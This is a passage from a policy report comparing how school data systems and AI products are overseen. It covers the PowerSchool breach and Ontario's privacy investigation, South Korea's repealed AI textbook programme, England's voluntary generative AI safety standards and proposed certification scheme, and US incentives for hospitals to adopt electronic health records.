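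The figures often quoted for the whole breach, 60 million students and 10 million teachers, come from the extortion threat. The thief may have been repeating PowerSchool's marketing, since the company's website then advertised that it served more than 60 million students. Plaintiffs allege about 50 million victims. They also say PowerSchool had more than 18,000 customers, but the number of districts that lost data was presumably smaller.

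The stolen data varied by institution. In Ontario it included medical conditions, discipline notes, custody details and, in some cases, social insurance numbers, the Canadian equivalent of US Social Security numbers. Most of the institutions that held health card, insurance or social insurance numbers admitted that they had no authority to collect them. Peel District School Board's records went back to 1965, so the theft exposed people who had left school decades before PowerSchool's system existed.

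PowerSchool paid a ransom and watched a video that appeared to show someone deleting the stolen files. On 4 May 2025, the Toronto and Peel school boards, among others, received new demands over the same data. PowerSchool said a member of the group behind the theft had gone rogue. The boards had no say in the original payment, and the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario advised them to assume that the thieves still had the data.

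### Sentences, lawsuits and commitments

Matthew Lane, a Massachusetts student, pleaded guilty to hacking and extorting two companies. In October 2025 a federal judge sentenced him to four years in prison and ordered him to pay about $14 million in restitution and a $25,000 fine. The Record's *PowerSchool hacker sentenced to 4 years in prison* reported that prosecutors had asked for seven years.

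Individuals and school districts across the United States sued PowerSchool. The Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation's *Transfer Order* (2025) covered 32 actions and noted 23 related ones, and a single federal court in San Diego now handles the litigation. The investment firm Bain Capital, which became PowerSchool's majority owner in October 2024, is also a defendant. The plaintiffs allege that Bain made the theft possible by pushing PowerSchool to move security work to cheaper contractors abroad.

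On 18 March 2026 the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California let much of the case against Bain Capital go ahead, in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendant Bain Capital's Motion* (2026). The judge took the plaintiffs' allegations as true, as courts must at that stage, so the order does not establish what Bain did. The school districts' claims for breach of contract also survived, according to *PowerSchool Holdings, Inc*, a page by KTMC, one of the law firms representing them. Those claims will test whether a district can recover anything when a supplier breaks a privacy promise.

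Canada's federal privacy commissioner dropped the complaints against PowerSchool in return for commitments from the company. In its *Letter of Commitment to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada* (2025), PowerSchool reported that support staff now had to connect through a private network with multi-factor authentication. It promised an independent security assessment by March 2026 and admitted no liability. Ontario's public-sector privacy laws apply to school boards but not to PowerSchool, so the boards were found to have broken the law on security, even though they did not run the portal.

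### A promise that nobody could check

The Ontario boards' main weakness was in checking that PowerSchool complied with its contracts. Most had no regular system for doing so, and many told the commissioner's investigator that they had relied on statements on the company's website that it held recognised security certifications. Every contract obliged PowerSchool to take reasonable security measures, and most gave the board access to the company's outside audit reports. But some contracts were out of date or missing clauses, and none appears to have required PowerSchool's own staff to use multi-factor authentication.

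When the boards asked for the 2024 audit reports during the investigation, PowerSchool withheld them until it had assurances of confidentiality, despite the contracts. The reports might not have helped much. The SOC 2 audit, in which an independent accountant examines a service company's controls, covered the student database but not the PowerSource portal. The penetration test, in which hired specialists try to break in, had the same gap. A reader would have had to notice that the portal was missing from the list of products examined. A third audit, against the international security standard ISO 27001, appears to have included PowerSource in June 2024, and it recorded no failures.

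An earlier inquiry had found the same weakness at the York Region board. The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *IPC concludes investigation into school board's use of cloud-based data service* reports that the board's contract with another supplier was reasonable but that the board had done too little to oversee the supplier's security. York Region was later among the 20 boards in the PowerSchool case.

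The American common agreement could have the same problem. It gives a district the right to see a supplier's yearly audit report on ten days' notice, if the district signs a confidentiality agreement and accepts reasonable redactions. The Ontario boards had a similar right but could not use it. Even if every supplier complied, Mount Mansfield would have to read reports covering more than 110 products. The general offer lets a thousand districts share one negotiation, but each district still has to inspect the supplier itself.

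Some districts pay for more than the contract. Mount Mansfield spends $1 per pupil a year on a non-profit cooperative whose staff negotiate agreements, watch for breaches and changes in suppliers' terms, and press suppliers to meet their obligations. Wallis suggested that Vermont could fund this for every district. Patricia Kosseim, Ontario's commissioner, asked larger boards to share their analyses of audits and penetration tests with other boards, much as US federal agencies reuse one another's cloud security approvals. She and her Alberta counterpart also want their governments to use public purchasing to strengthen boards' bargaining position, according to *Ontario and Alberta privacy commissioners release investigation findings into PowerSchool breach* (Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta, 2025).

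### Would districts have been safer on their own?

Defenders of large suppliers can fairly argue that small districts would do worse without them. PowerSchool had a round-the-clock security centre, while one of its Ontario customers had no breach response plan and two kept firewall logs for a week or less. MIT RAISE, a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that works on AI and education, counted more than 1,600 data breaches in American school districts.

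The reply is probably right about the average district, although a raw count cannot show whether districts or suppliers suffer more breaches per pupil, and some of the 1,600 may have begun with a supplier. Breaches also differ in size. A district that runs its own system badly loses only its own records, while one support worker's password opened databases in two countries, a clear case of correlated failure. A district that accepts the reply and moves to a large supplier still has to choose among several, with little way of telling which is secure.

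Keeping the system in-house would not have removed the risk either, as the two Ontario institutions with their own servers found. They still needed PowerSchool to maintain the software, and the intruder came in through the maintenance connection. If PowerSchool's account is right, leaving that connection closed did work as a safeguard. The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario now recommends opening it only for as long as a repair takes, which a board can do without knowing anything about PowerSchool's internal security.

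## South Korea's AI textbooks: a national mandate withdrawn

South Korea's education ministry planned to put AI textbooks reviewed by state bodies into schools nationwide, whereas American school districts each buy their own software. The ministry announced the plan in early 2023 and approved 76 titles in 2024. In January 2025, two months before the textbooks reached classrooms, it dropped the requirement to use them. In August 2025 the National Assembly removed their legal status as textbooks.

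### The plan of June 2023

The ministry's detailed plan, *AI 디지털교과서 추진방안(안)* (2023), describes a teacher who wants to help every pupil individually but, with dozens in the room, ends up teaching to the average. An AI textbook would diagnose what each pupil had understood, recommend exercises and act as a tutor. Pupils, parents and teachers would each see the results on a dashboard. The ministry also hoped families would spend less on private tutoring, which widens the gap between rich and poor pupils.

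The plan would introduce AI textbooks in 2025 for maths, English and informatics, and for Korean in special education. Other subjects would follow by 2028. The plan left out the first two years of primary school and subjects such as music, art and physical education.

South Korea already had ordinary digital textbooks, which the ministry had tried in 296 research schools between 2014 and 2017 before extending them to other schools. In 2022, only 13.1% of pupils in the later primary years, 15.2% in middle schools and 8.7% in high schools opened the software that displays them. The plan attributed this low use partly to the books, which differed little from print and gave every pupil the same material, and it proposed AI as the remedy.

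### How the ministry approved the books

Korean publishers submit textbooks for official review, and schools choose among the ones that pass. For the AI versions, the ministry proposed that the two institutes that already assess digital textbooks would judge the content, and the state agency for educational technology would judge how the software worked. Education technology companies could take part only in partnership with an established publisher.

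The ministry's development guidelines were to cover security and privacy, a common login, data formats and accessibility. World Education Blog's *AI textbooks to arrive in Korea* notes that the privacy rules followed Korea's data protection law. Privacy mattered because the plan's examples of data to collect include a pupil's region and sex, every right and wrong answer, time spent, survey answers about feelings, and a measure of concentration based on activity while logged in. A national data hub would help analyse the data.

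The textbooks' accuracy depended on the content review and a procedure for corrections. Publishers would have to register any change to an approved book, and experts would review it before the ministry approved it. From 2025, ten teachers per commercial title would report on how it worked in class, and researchers would follow the results for up to ten years.

On paper, this pooled assessment went well beyond what all but the largest American districts could do for themselves. But the monitoring would begin only once the books were in use. South Korea's state auditor, the Board of Audit and Inspection, reported in December 2025 that the ministry had run no pilot, according to Asia Business Daily's *Board of Audit and Inspection*. The ministry had piloted its earlier digital textbooks, even though they were much simpler products.

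The review was also short. Kang Kyung-sook, a lawmaker who opposed the programme, told parliament that print textbooks take 18 months to develop, nine months to review and six months to prepare for schools. The AI textbooks took 12, three and three months, according to Rest of World, a news site that covers technology outside the West. The whole process took 18 months instead of 33, and reviewers had a third of the usual time even though they had to examine software as well as content.

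Publishers lost some of their already short development time because the ministry invited submissions on 31 August 2023 but did not issue key technical specifications until December. The auditors said that publishers then had to redesign their systems, which raised the risk of delay and poorer quality.

### From requirement to repeal

The 2023 plan promised each school only a choice between publishers' AI textbooks. In October 2023 the ministry told publishers that every school would have to adopt one.

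Opposition grew during 2024. A parents' petition against the books gathered 56,505 signatures. In November a teachers' union and civic groups sued the education minister, Lee Ju-ho, for abuse of authority. Regional education chiefs asked the ministry to slow down, and the ministry dropped Korean and home economics from the programme and postponed social studies and science to 2027. But it kept to its timetable for the first subjects. The Korea Herald's *AI textbook in classrooms* describes the ministry showing reporters the 76 approved titles, for pupils in the third, fourth and seventh grades and the first year of high school.

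The textbooks were the flagship education policy of President Yoon Suk Yeol, whom parliament impeached after he declared martial law in December 2024. Parliament also passed a bill to strip the books of textbook status, but the acting president vetoed it. In January 2025 the ministry gave way and let each school decide whether to use them that year. The books arrived in March as planned. Yoon lost office in April, and Lee Jae-myung, who had promised to rescind the policy, won the presidential election that followed.

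On 4 August 2025 the Democratic Party, now in government, passed a new version of the bill without support from other parties. Choi (2025), in *South Korea pulls plug on AI textbooks*, explains that the law now limits textbooks to printed books and e-books and excludes learning software that uses AI. The change took effect on 14 August. Schools could still use the products as supplementary material, but they lost the funding that came with textbook status.

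### Signing up and logging in

Kang's figures, published by Rest of World, show that 37% of schools signed up in the first semester and 19%, or 2,095 schools, in the semester that began in September 2025. Other counts for the spring are nearer 30%, perhaps because they differ in how they treat schools that used the books for only one subject. The autumn drop shows little about what schools thought of the books, because schools that wanted to continue now had to pay for the subscriptions themselves.

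Sign-up rates also overstate how much pupils used the books. The auditors examined log-ins from March to the end of May 2025 at schools that had chosen them. On average, 8.1% of pupils used the books on more than ten days, and 60% never logged in. In the first year of high school, 72.8% never opened the English book. If about a third of schools signed up, very roughly 3% of the pupils for whom the ministry had approved the books used them regularly.

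In July the auditors surveyed 513 English and maths teachers at these schools, and 85.5% had never used the books or had stopped. The most common reason, which 53% gave, was that the AI version was a digitised paper textbook with little extra benefit. Meyer and Rowan's theory of decoupling suggests that schools would formally adopt safeguards without following them in practice. Here, unusually, the schools formally adopted the AI tool itself, and most of the teachers surveyed did not use it.

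In December 2024, the Korean Teachers and Education Workers Union surveyed 2,626 teachers, and 98.5% said the training on offer was insufficient, according to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *South Korea slows down on AI education*. Training was probably inadequate, but this widely quoted figure is not a reliable measure of how many Korean teachers thought so. The union was one of the groups that had sued the minister a month earlier, and teachers who answer a union's questions about a policy it is fighting are unlikely to be a cross-section of the profession. The survey also predates the launch, so none of the respondents had taught a normal term with the books. Another teachers' organisation had welcomed the ministry's plan to spend $760 million on training over three years.

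The public cost was more than 1.2 trillion won (about $850 million), and publishers invested around 800 billion won of their own. The public figure includes equipment and teacher training, some of which will have outlasted the textbooks.

### The case for the textbooks

The former government's best argument was about equality. Children whose parents pay for private tutoring already get individual attention, and a textbook that adapts to the pupil would offer some of it to everyone. On this view, making the books optional was a mistake. Lee Ju-ho blamed the opposition for the uneven distribution that followed and warned that it would widen educational disparities. His warning is sound only if the books help pupils learn, and the figures on sign-ups, log-ins and teachers' opinions don't show whether they do.

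Publishers said they had followed the country's security rules and stored no personal data about pupils. This is hard to reconcile with the range of data in the 2023 plan, unless the records were kept in the ministry's systems rather than the companies'. Kim Jong-hee of Dong-A Publishing told Rest of World that the books gave extra support to struggling pupils, those with disabilities and children whose families were not confident in Korean. Kim thought the issue had become too political and that pupils needed more hands-on time with the books to benefit.

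A survey by the publishers and the Korea Textbook Association offers some support. Financial News' *75% of Teachers Who Used AIDT "Helpful for Classes"* (2025) reports that more than three-quarters of teachers who actively used the books found them useful. The survey came out three days before the Assembly's vote, and both organizations stood to lose a great deal. Active users were also probably a small group, since the audit found that only 14.5% of teachers had kept using the books. Still, some teachers liked them. Kim Cha-myung, a primary school teacher near Seoul, said they saved time and helped weaker pupils, who enjoyed the game-like exercises.

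The publishers' financial grievance is stronger than their evidence about teaching. The ministry had told them that every school would have to buy the textbooks, so they hired engineers and researchers.

### What went wrong

The tools, pace, consultation and politics all went wrong to some degree, and they affected one another. Politics seems to explain who signed up better than it explains who used the books. In conservative Daegu, where Yoon had won 75% of the vote, 98% of schools adopted the AI textbooks for at least one subject, compared with 8% in more liberal Sejong, 9% in South Jeolla and 12% in Gwangju. Nearly every school in one city is unlikely to have reached the same decision independently, so regional education offices probably had a lot of influence over a choice that formally belonged to schools. However, these four regions were picked to illustrate a pattern and may overstate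 it.

Partisanship is a less convincing explanation for why some pupils in participating schools never logged in. Problems with the product and with preparation for its use are likelier causes. Pupils and teachers complained of factual errors, technical faults that delayed lessons, and material that did not match the pupil's level. Choi and Kim, in *초등교사의 AI 디지털 교과서 사용의도에 미치는 요인에 관한 연구*, surveyed primary teachers in and around Seoul and found that the expected benefit to their teaching influenced their intention to use the books more than ease of use, other people's views or practical support did. If they are right, more training would have had a limited effect, because teachers saw the digital book as a copy of the printed one.

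A longer schedule might have produced better tools, so their quality is hard to judge separately from the pace. Even Kim Cha-myung, who liked the books, said the programme failed because the ministry rushed it.

The failures of consultation are the best documented. The auditors found that the ministry decided the policy in seven internal meetings. It held 22 events such as forums and workshops, but never asked pupils, parents or teachers whether or when to introduce the books, or whether to make them compulsory. It also left the regional education offices to pay for subscriptions out of their general grants without consulting them, and the bill was expected to rise from 336 billion won in 2025 to 1.07 trillion won in 2028. Regional officials therefore had a reason to resist that was unrelated to party politics or teaching.

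The lack of a pilot was probably the most damaging of these failures. A one-term trial in a few dozen schools would have revealed the low log-in rates while there was still time to fix the books or stop the rollout.

### Weak evidence against mandates

The mandate never took effect. Schools could refuse the books from the day they arrived, so the low use in 2025 is evidence about voluntary adoption of a product that publishers had built for a compulsory market. A mandate might have increased use, or it might have put the books in more schools that used them just as little.

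The president's impeachment makes the case even harder to interpret, because the policy lost its sponsor before the first lesson and the new government had campaigned against it. A mandate that ran for years, such as England's earlier national health IT programme, is a better test of central control. Korea's mandate covered the use of a product, so its failure is not evidence against requiring safeguards while letting schools choose their own tools, which is roughly England's approach to products for schools.

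The auditors asked the ministry to run pilots before introducing new kinds of textbook, set technical standards before inviting submissions, and consult regional offices on costs, but the ministry could follow all these recommendations and still impose a mandate.

### The position in 2026

The publishers have had no success in court so far. On 23 July 2026 the Seoul Administrative Court dismissed a suit by Chunjae and YBM against the move to school-by-school choice, without ruling on the merits. The two publishers were considering an appeal (이데일리, *'AIDT' 선택 도입 취소소송 1심 각하…발행사들 "항소 검토"*, 2026). In August the same court dismissed a separate suit by Chunjae over the ministry's notice on fees (박, *법원, 천재교과서 'AI 디지털교과서 이용료 고시' 소송 각하*, 2026).

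Publishers have cut staff and research. 박 (2026) reported in the Electronic Times article *AI교육 외치는 정부, 에듀테크는 푸대접* that Visang Education spent 37% less on research in the first three quarters of 2026 than a year earlier, and i-Scream Media 66% less, although both companies' sales and profits rose. The government had no new policy for the industry, and a bill to support it had stalled.

The ministry has turned to teaching about AI, and this time the teachers who will use the textbooks are also writing them. 교육부's *인공지능(AI) 교과, 교원이 주도하여 교육자료부터 인정교과서까지 만든다* (2026), a press release, announced textbooks for 16 AI-related subjects, for use from March 2028.

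The repeal also affected safety checks, because the ministry had tied them to textbook status. When the Assembly removed that status, the ministry said it would suspend the review then under way. A school that still subscribes presumably can no longer count on the ministry to approve each update. The devices also remain in schools. 이데일리's *학생 태블릿 454만대 풀고 유해사이트 접속 파악은 뒷전* (2026) reported in October that Korea had distributed 4.54 million of them to pupils, and that more than half of the regional education offices did not monitor whether pupils used them to visit harmful websites.

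## England's schools: national product standards, local purchasing

English schools choose and buy their own software, much as American districts do. England's Department for Education (DfE) publishes a description, addressed mainly to suppliers, of what a safe generative AI product should do. It does not require any school to use AI, and it does not approve AI products as South Korea's ministry did.

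This arrangement lets one supplier change practice in thousands of schools at once. A primary school with no IT specialist can't test whether a chatbot's filter works in Polish. If the supplier improves the filter, every customer benefits without having to write a policy or copy a neighbour. But suppliers are free to ignore the description, and no official inspection shows whether they have followed it.

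### From expectations to standards

Work on the standards began in 2024 with a review of research, interviews with experts and a ministerial meeting with technology companies, according to the slides *Generative AI in Education* (2026). The Department for Education published the first version, *Generative AI* (2025), on 22 January 2025 as a set of "product safety expectations". It focused on outcomes and let suppliers decide how to achieve them. Leading technology firms helped write it, according to The Independent's *Phillipson to set out plans to use technology to 'modernise' education system*. Their help probably made the expectations more practical, though companies also have an interest in rules that their products already meet.

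In the second half of 2025 the department interviewed more experts, and more than 1,000 pupils took part in discussions in their schools. On 19 January 2026 it published a longer version, renamed the "expectations" as "standards" and added four areas: cognitive development, emotional and social development, mental health, and manipulation. In *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations*, Davies (2026) attributes many of the changes to the pupils' discussions. According to Education Business, Bridget Phillipson, then education secretary, also attributed the changes to high-profile cases that had drawn attention to a possible link between unregulated conversational AI and self-harm.

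### What a safe product should do

The Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2026) says suppliers should state a product's purpose and intended users, and support any claim about its benefits with evidence. It then covers seven areas, from filtering to governance, some of which apply only to products that pupils use.

| Area | Who uses the product | What the department expects |
|---|---|---|
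| Filtering | Pupils | The product blocks harmful content throughout a conversation, across languages and images, and on pupils' own phones when they use a school account |
| Monitoring and reporting | Pupils | It records prompts and responses, and alerts staff when a pupil seeks harmful content or discloses a possible safeguarding problem |
| Security | Pupils or teachers | It resists "jailbreaking", meaning attempts to trick it into ignoring its restrictions, and the supplier tests new versions before release |
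| Privacy | Pupils or teachers | The supplier explains its use of data in language suited to the user's age and assesses the risks to personal data throughout the product's life |
| Intellectual property | Pupils or teachers | The supplier does not train models on users' work without the copyright owner's permission |
| Design and testing | Pupils or teachers | The supplier tests with a realistic range of users, including children if children will use the product |
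| Governance | Pupils or teachers | The supplier assesses risks, handles complaints and makes its safety policies available |

These expectations go further on AI than the American districts' shared contract, which has no AI provision. The strictest limit on training comes from copyright. Under the privacy heading, a supplier may train a model on personal data if it has confirmed a lawful basis. But a pupil normally owns the copyright in an essay, so under the intellectual property heading the supplier needs a parent's permission to train on it if the pupil is under 18.

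The four areas added in 2026 are more prescriptive. To protect cognitive development, a tutoring product should start with hints, ask the pupil to try a first step, and show a full solution only after a genuine attempt. It should also report to teachers how often pupils rely on it instead of thinking for themselves, for example by pasting in text or accepting a suggestion that fills most of the answer.

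The rules on emotional development are meant to stop pupils treating a product as a friend. The product should avoid phrases such as "I think" and should not have a name or avatar that suggests a person, except in a short, clearly marked exercise such as role-play in a language lesson. Pupils should have time limits that only a teacher or administrator can lift. On mental health, the product should look for signs of distress, including mentions of self-harm, a sudden increase in requests for help and spikes in use at night. It should then direct the pupil to human help and, where necessary, alert the school's safeguarding lead, the member of staff responsible for child protection.

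Manipulation is the only new area that also applies to products for teachers. The department wants suppliers to avoid flattery, false confidence, guilt and peer pressure, and to keep advertising out of teaching material.

An inspector could check some of this in an afternoon by opening the product, asking for the answer to a fractions problem and seeing whether it gives a hint. Other requirements are much harder to judge. The department expects filters to work "effectively and reliably" but sets no error rate and describes no test, so two suppliers with very different filters could both claim to comply. It is also unclear what counts as a genuine attempt by a nine-year-old. AIEOU, a research group at Oxford University, has asked in its *Call for Submissions* for visual examples of products that meet the standards, fail them or fall in between, which suggests that people who have read the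 standards closely still disagree about how to apply them.

The lack of error rates matters most for the mental health alerts. The warning signs include references to depression, so a pupil writing an essay about depression could set off an alert. If the threshold is too low, the safeguarding lead gets dozens of false alarms and may stop reading them. If it is too high, the product misses a child in danger. The software can detect warning signs for a small school, but a member of staff still has to follow up every alert.

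The standards also require monitoring that reduces pupils' privacy. Suppliers have to record conversations, measure how emotionally engaged each pupil is and look for signs of a mental health crisis. The department tells them to store only the minimum data and restrict access to it, but a product that follows every rule will still hold more sensitive information about a child than most school software does.

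### Guidance for suppliers, duties for schools

The standards are advisory and are written for suppliers rather than for the institutions that use the products. The department says only that schools and colleges "may also find these standards helpful" when choosing products. National policy in England therefore describes safeguards more than it requires them.

Suppliers do have legal obligations. For each of the seven areas in the table, the department lists laws or official codes that apply to schools or suppliers, such as data protection law and the Equality Act, and says that meeting the standard could help with compliance. It lists none for the four new areas. The Online Safety Act partly overlaps with these new areas, because it requires the services it regulates to keep children away from content that encourages suicide or self-harm. But among generative AI services, it applies only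 to those that let users share content with one another or that search live websites. A self-contained AI maths tutor could fall outside the Act, leaving little besides the standards to discourage its supplier from giving it a friendly name and a face.

Schools have more legal responsibility than suppliers. Since 2016, English schools have had a statutory duty to provide appropriate filtering and monitoring (Powell, *School Issued Devices Should Not Rely on Filtering Alone*). The Department for Education also wants every school to meet six digital standards by 2030, including ones on filtering and cyber security (*Narrowing the digital divide in schools and colleges*). If a classroom chatbot gives a pupil harmful material, the school may have broken a legal duty, while the supplier has only departed from guidance.

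### Who complies

Most of what suppliers have published about compliance consists of their own statements that they comply. Teachmate (2026), whose AI platform for teachers has more than 380,000 users in education and reaches 2,300 schools, published a table explaining how it meets each standard. It said that the filtering standard did not apply because pupils do not use the product, which is a fair reading of the text. The table may be accurate, but a school reading it has only the supplier's word. Two Teachmate executives had also worked with the department on developing the standards, so the company is more likely than most to understand and meet them.

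Around the time the new standards came out, Davies suspected that many tools already in schools would not yet meet them. This suspicion was not based on testing, but it is plausible because suppliers had built those products before the department discouraged full answers and friendly personalities.

*A child rights audit of GenAI in EdTech* (Atabey et al., 2025) assessed a group of generative AI tools against children's rights, and a companion study, *(Un)fairness by design*, tested the same tools against the UK data protection regulator's code for online services that children use. The researchers chose the tools after consulting young people, educators and developers, and worked through them as a user would, so the findings depend much less on suppliers' own accounts. Neither study gives a compliance rate for the 2026 standards, because both used other criteria and the first audit came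 out before the standards existed.

The EDDS Institute told a parliamentary committee that existing certification and procurement schemes rely heavily on vendors' documents and do not give reliable assurance. The institute has itself audited education technology platforms, so it might be expected to favour audits, but the Ontario school boards' experience with PowerSchool supports its complaint.

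### The Information Commissioner's audits

The best evidence on how suppliers behave concerns personal data. In 2024 and 2025 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, audited 28 education technology ("edtech") providers whose products are widely used in UK schools, and it described the audits in *Edtech examined* (2026). The audits covered edtech in general, and the ICO checked compliance with data protection law, not the department's AI standards.

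In law, a controller decides why and how to use personal data, while a processor only follows the controller's instructions. The most important finding was that most of the providers thought they were processors working for the school, but almost 70% were acting as controllers for at least some of what they did, according to a law firm's summary, Burges Salmon's *ICO spotlight on edtech*. This can happen when a company uses children's information to develop its products. The school then believes it is in charge of all the data, while the company makes some of the decisions without accepting legal responsibility for them. The 5Rights Foundation, which campaigns for children's rights online, said in *ICO audit confirms serious concerns about children's data in education technology* that this fitted its long-standing concern that some providers leave schools to carry the legal burden.

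The regulator also found incomplete records of where data went, weak limits on how much data companies kept and for how long, and contracts with too little detail (UKTN, *ICO flags data protection concerns across UK edtech*, 2026). Schools Week's *Ed tech companies used pupil data without telling schools* reports that 70% of providers had failed to document data breaches or had used incorrect processes to handle them. These would be the most serious weaknesses in a product that logs children's conversations and looks for signs of distress. The regulator also told providers to supervise their subcontractors more closely, according to the law firm Mills & Reeve.

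The auditors made 596 recommendations, about 21 for each provider, and the providers accepted 98% of them. UKTN reported that companies were implementing the vast majority. This response suggests that many of the failings came from confusion or neglect and that outside inspection can correct them.

Government Technology's *ICO warns edtech providers over data protection* reports that the audits were voluntary, that each covered a single point in time, and that the regulator received no evidence that the shortcomings had harmed children. Companies that volunteer for an audit are probably more careful than those that refuse, so problems may well be more common across the market. The regulator did not name the companies, so a school can't tell whether its supplier was one of the 28 or how it did. The audits therefore improved the companies inspected without helping schools choose between them.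 The government plans a statutory code on children's data in digital education, which would give at least the privacy part of this field some legal force.

### The proposed certification scheme

A certificate would give schools the information that the anonymous audits left out. *Ministers plan 'ed tech certification scheme'* (Kenney, 2026) reported on 8 October 2026 that ministers wanted one, with few details and no indication of whether firms would have to take part. On 10 November the department opened a consultation, which runs until 4 February 2027.

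The scheme would cover more than generative AI. Lucas (2026), in *Ed tech certification scheme*, lists filtering tools and management information systems, which, like PowerSchool's product, hold pupils' records. Tes' *DfE sets out edtech safety standards* (2026) adds AI tutors and platforms for pupils with special educational needs. Suppliers would have to design their products to "minimise the risk of emotional or developmental harm to children", and the scheme would also address data protection and harmful content. It would assess safety, but schools would still have to find out for themselves whether a product helps pupils learn.

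Accounts seem to differ on who would assess products. Lucas reports that the department would run the scheme in-house, while the UK Safer Internet Centre welcomes it as "independent assurance" in *DfE Launches Consultation into Certification Scheme for EdTech and AI Products* (2026). The accounts are consistent if "independent" means independent of the supplier. The department would still be in an awkward position if it ran the scheme, because it also promotes technology in schools and would have to withhold certificates from products it may want schools to use.

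Participation would be voluntary at first, but ministers said it could become a legal requirement for suppliers if too few came forward. Schools would still be free to buy what they like, although the department could press them to prefer certified products through statutory guidance, which it already uses for filtering and monitoring.

Ministers have not sent a consistent message about the products. The department's standards list personal tutors and chatbots among the legitimate uses. But a week after the consultation opened, the education minister Paul Waugh said in answer to a Conservative question that AI chatbots should not be used in schools, according to Tes' *AI chatbots should not be used in schools, says minister* (2026). He may have meant general chatbots rather than products made for classrooms, a distinction that would matter to a supplier deciding whether to pay for the design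 changes.

### Too weak, too slow or too costly?

Long before the consultation, 5Rights supported amending a data protection bill to require both a code of practice and a certification scheme (5Rights Foundation's *Time for a Code of Practice for tech used in schools*). More recently, the government rejected amendments on edtech standards to the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Bill and said only that it would "consider consulting" on certifying generative AI tools (5Rights Foundation's *UK government declines to introduce edtech standards as classroom tech expands unchecked*). The November proposal goes further because it also covers ordinary edtech and includes a possible legal duty.

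The wider scope addresses one of the campaign's strongest points. Researchers at a centre that 5Rights runs with the London School of Economics found public rankings, behaviour tracking and targeted advertising in technology used in UK schools, according to the 5Rights Foundation's *Social media style design is already in the classroom, new research finds* (2026). The department's rules against manipulation apply only to generative AI, so they don't cover a conventional quiz app with the same features.

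The objection that the scheme is too weak still applies while it is voluntary. Suppliers who expect to pass will apply first. A missing certificate could mean that the product failed, its maker never applied or the application is in a queue, and a school could not tell which. Once most suppliers have certificates, a missing one becomes a useful warning. The threat of legislation may get the scheme to that point, provided ministers say in advance how low uptake must be before they legislate.

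The critics have a good case that the department is moving too slowly. More than two years will have passed between the department first publishing its expectations and the consultation closing. It will then have to settle the rules and build the scheme, while schools continue to buy products. Some of this delay is justified, as South Korea's hurried review of its AI textbooks suggests. But the department could publish test questions and pass marks for the existing standards without waiting for a certificate, and suppliers and schools could use them immediately.

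The cost to small suppliers is harder to assess without knowing the fees. If certification enforces the standards, much of the cost would come from meeting them. They call for child mental health expertise, safety training for technical staff, a published plan for monitoring effects on children's development and a crisis protocol. A firm with ten customer schools would pay nearly as much for these as a firm with 2,000. If small firms left the market, schools would depend on fewer suppliers, which would raise the risk of one fault affecting many schools at once.

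Certification could also help small firms, because a school that can't judge safety will tend to buy from a company it knows, and a certificate gives an unknown company evidence to show. On balance, the cost is a stronger reason to lower fees for small firms and vary the checks by product than to have no scheme. Checks could be lighter for a lesson planner than for a chatbot that talks to children, as they already partly are under the department's standards.

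Whatever the department certifies, it will have to decide how much of a product the certificate covers and for how long, since a supplier may replace the underlying model months after the assessment. A certificate that left out a connection like PowerSchool's support portal would falsely reassure every school that relied on it.

Web filtering in English schools is a small example of how certification and local checks can work together. Since 2024 the UK Safer Internet Centre has accredited filtering systems, and it lists accredited products alongside self-certified ones. In *Filtering accreditation scheme and provider responses*, it warns that no filter is 100% effective and that schools must check their own, and it directs them to TestFiltering.com to do so. A similar set of test questions for AI tutors would let a teacher check in a few minutes whether a certified product behaves as promised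 on the school's own devices.

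## Electronic health records in the United States: paying hospitals to adopt

The United States has certified hospital record software for well over a decade, and in 2009 Congress offered to pay hospitals that used certified electronic health records. This software holds patients' histories and test results, and doctors order drugs through it. Hospitals choose their own suppliers, so the offer put central pressure on thousands of separate decisions. It is the best-measured case of such pressure, because Congress left out some kinds of hospital and researchers could compare them with the eligible ones. Little of the software was AI, and its drug warnings mostly follow fixed rules, but a hospital has to set up and check those warnings much as it would an AI tool.

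### The payments and their conditions

The Health Information Technology for Economic and Clinical Health (HITECH) Act, part of the economic stimulus package of February 2009, offered hospitals and eligible physicians money to adopt electronic health records. According to *Association of the Meaningful Use Electronic Health Record Incentive Program*, the Act authorised tens of billions of dollars for these payments. To qualify, recipients had to buy the software and certify that they met standards for its "meaningful use", which grew more demanding over three stages. Stage 1 gave clinicians 15 core objectives and concentrated on recording and reporting clinical information electronically. Stage 2 required more functions and encouraged clinicians to use the information to improve care.

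To get a product certified, its supplier had to attest that the product met the government's criteria and pass testing by an accredited independent body.

Penalties followed the payments. From 2015, clinicians who did not participate lost part of their federal reimbursement. Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, still cuts payments to hospitals that are not "meaningful users" of electronic records, under what is now its Promoting Interoperability Program. HFMA's *Fiscal Year 2027 Medicare Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026), a summary by an association of health-care finance managers, reports that Medicare will raise its hospital payment rates by 2.3% in the 2027 fiscal year. The penalty subtracts 2.4 percentage points, so rates for a hospital that is not a meaningful user will fall by 0.1%.

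Hospitals could refuse the payments, as states could refuse federal highway money, but almost none did. *The digital divide among U.S. Hospitals delivering health services to populations* reports that 98% of hospitals took part, presumably counting only those that qualified, and that they received $21.8 billion.

### The hospitals that Congress left out

The share of non-federal hospitals with electronic records rose from 9.4% in 2008 to 83.8% in 2015, according to *Forecasting the Maturation of Electronic Health Record Functions Among US Hospitals*. But as the software improved, hospitals might have bought it even without being paid to.

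Julia Adler-Milstein of the University of Michigan and Ashish Jha of Harvard tested this in a 2017 paper in the journal *Health Affairs*. They compared acute-care hospitals, which treat short-term illness and injury and qualified for payments, with rehabilitation, long-term care and psychiatric hospitals, which did not (American Hospital Association, 2016). Using data from 2008 to 2015, they calculated how many percentage points each group's adoption rate gained per year before and after the payments began. The table uses the results in the University of Michigan's *Program that paid hospitals to adopt electronic records delivers dramatic results* (2017), and the last column is calculated from them.

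| Group | Hospitals | Yearly gain, 2008–10 | Yearly gain, 2011–15 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible for payments | 4,268 | 3.2 points | 14.2 points | +11.0 |
| Not eligible | 851 | 0.1 points | 3.3 points | +3.2 |

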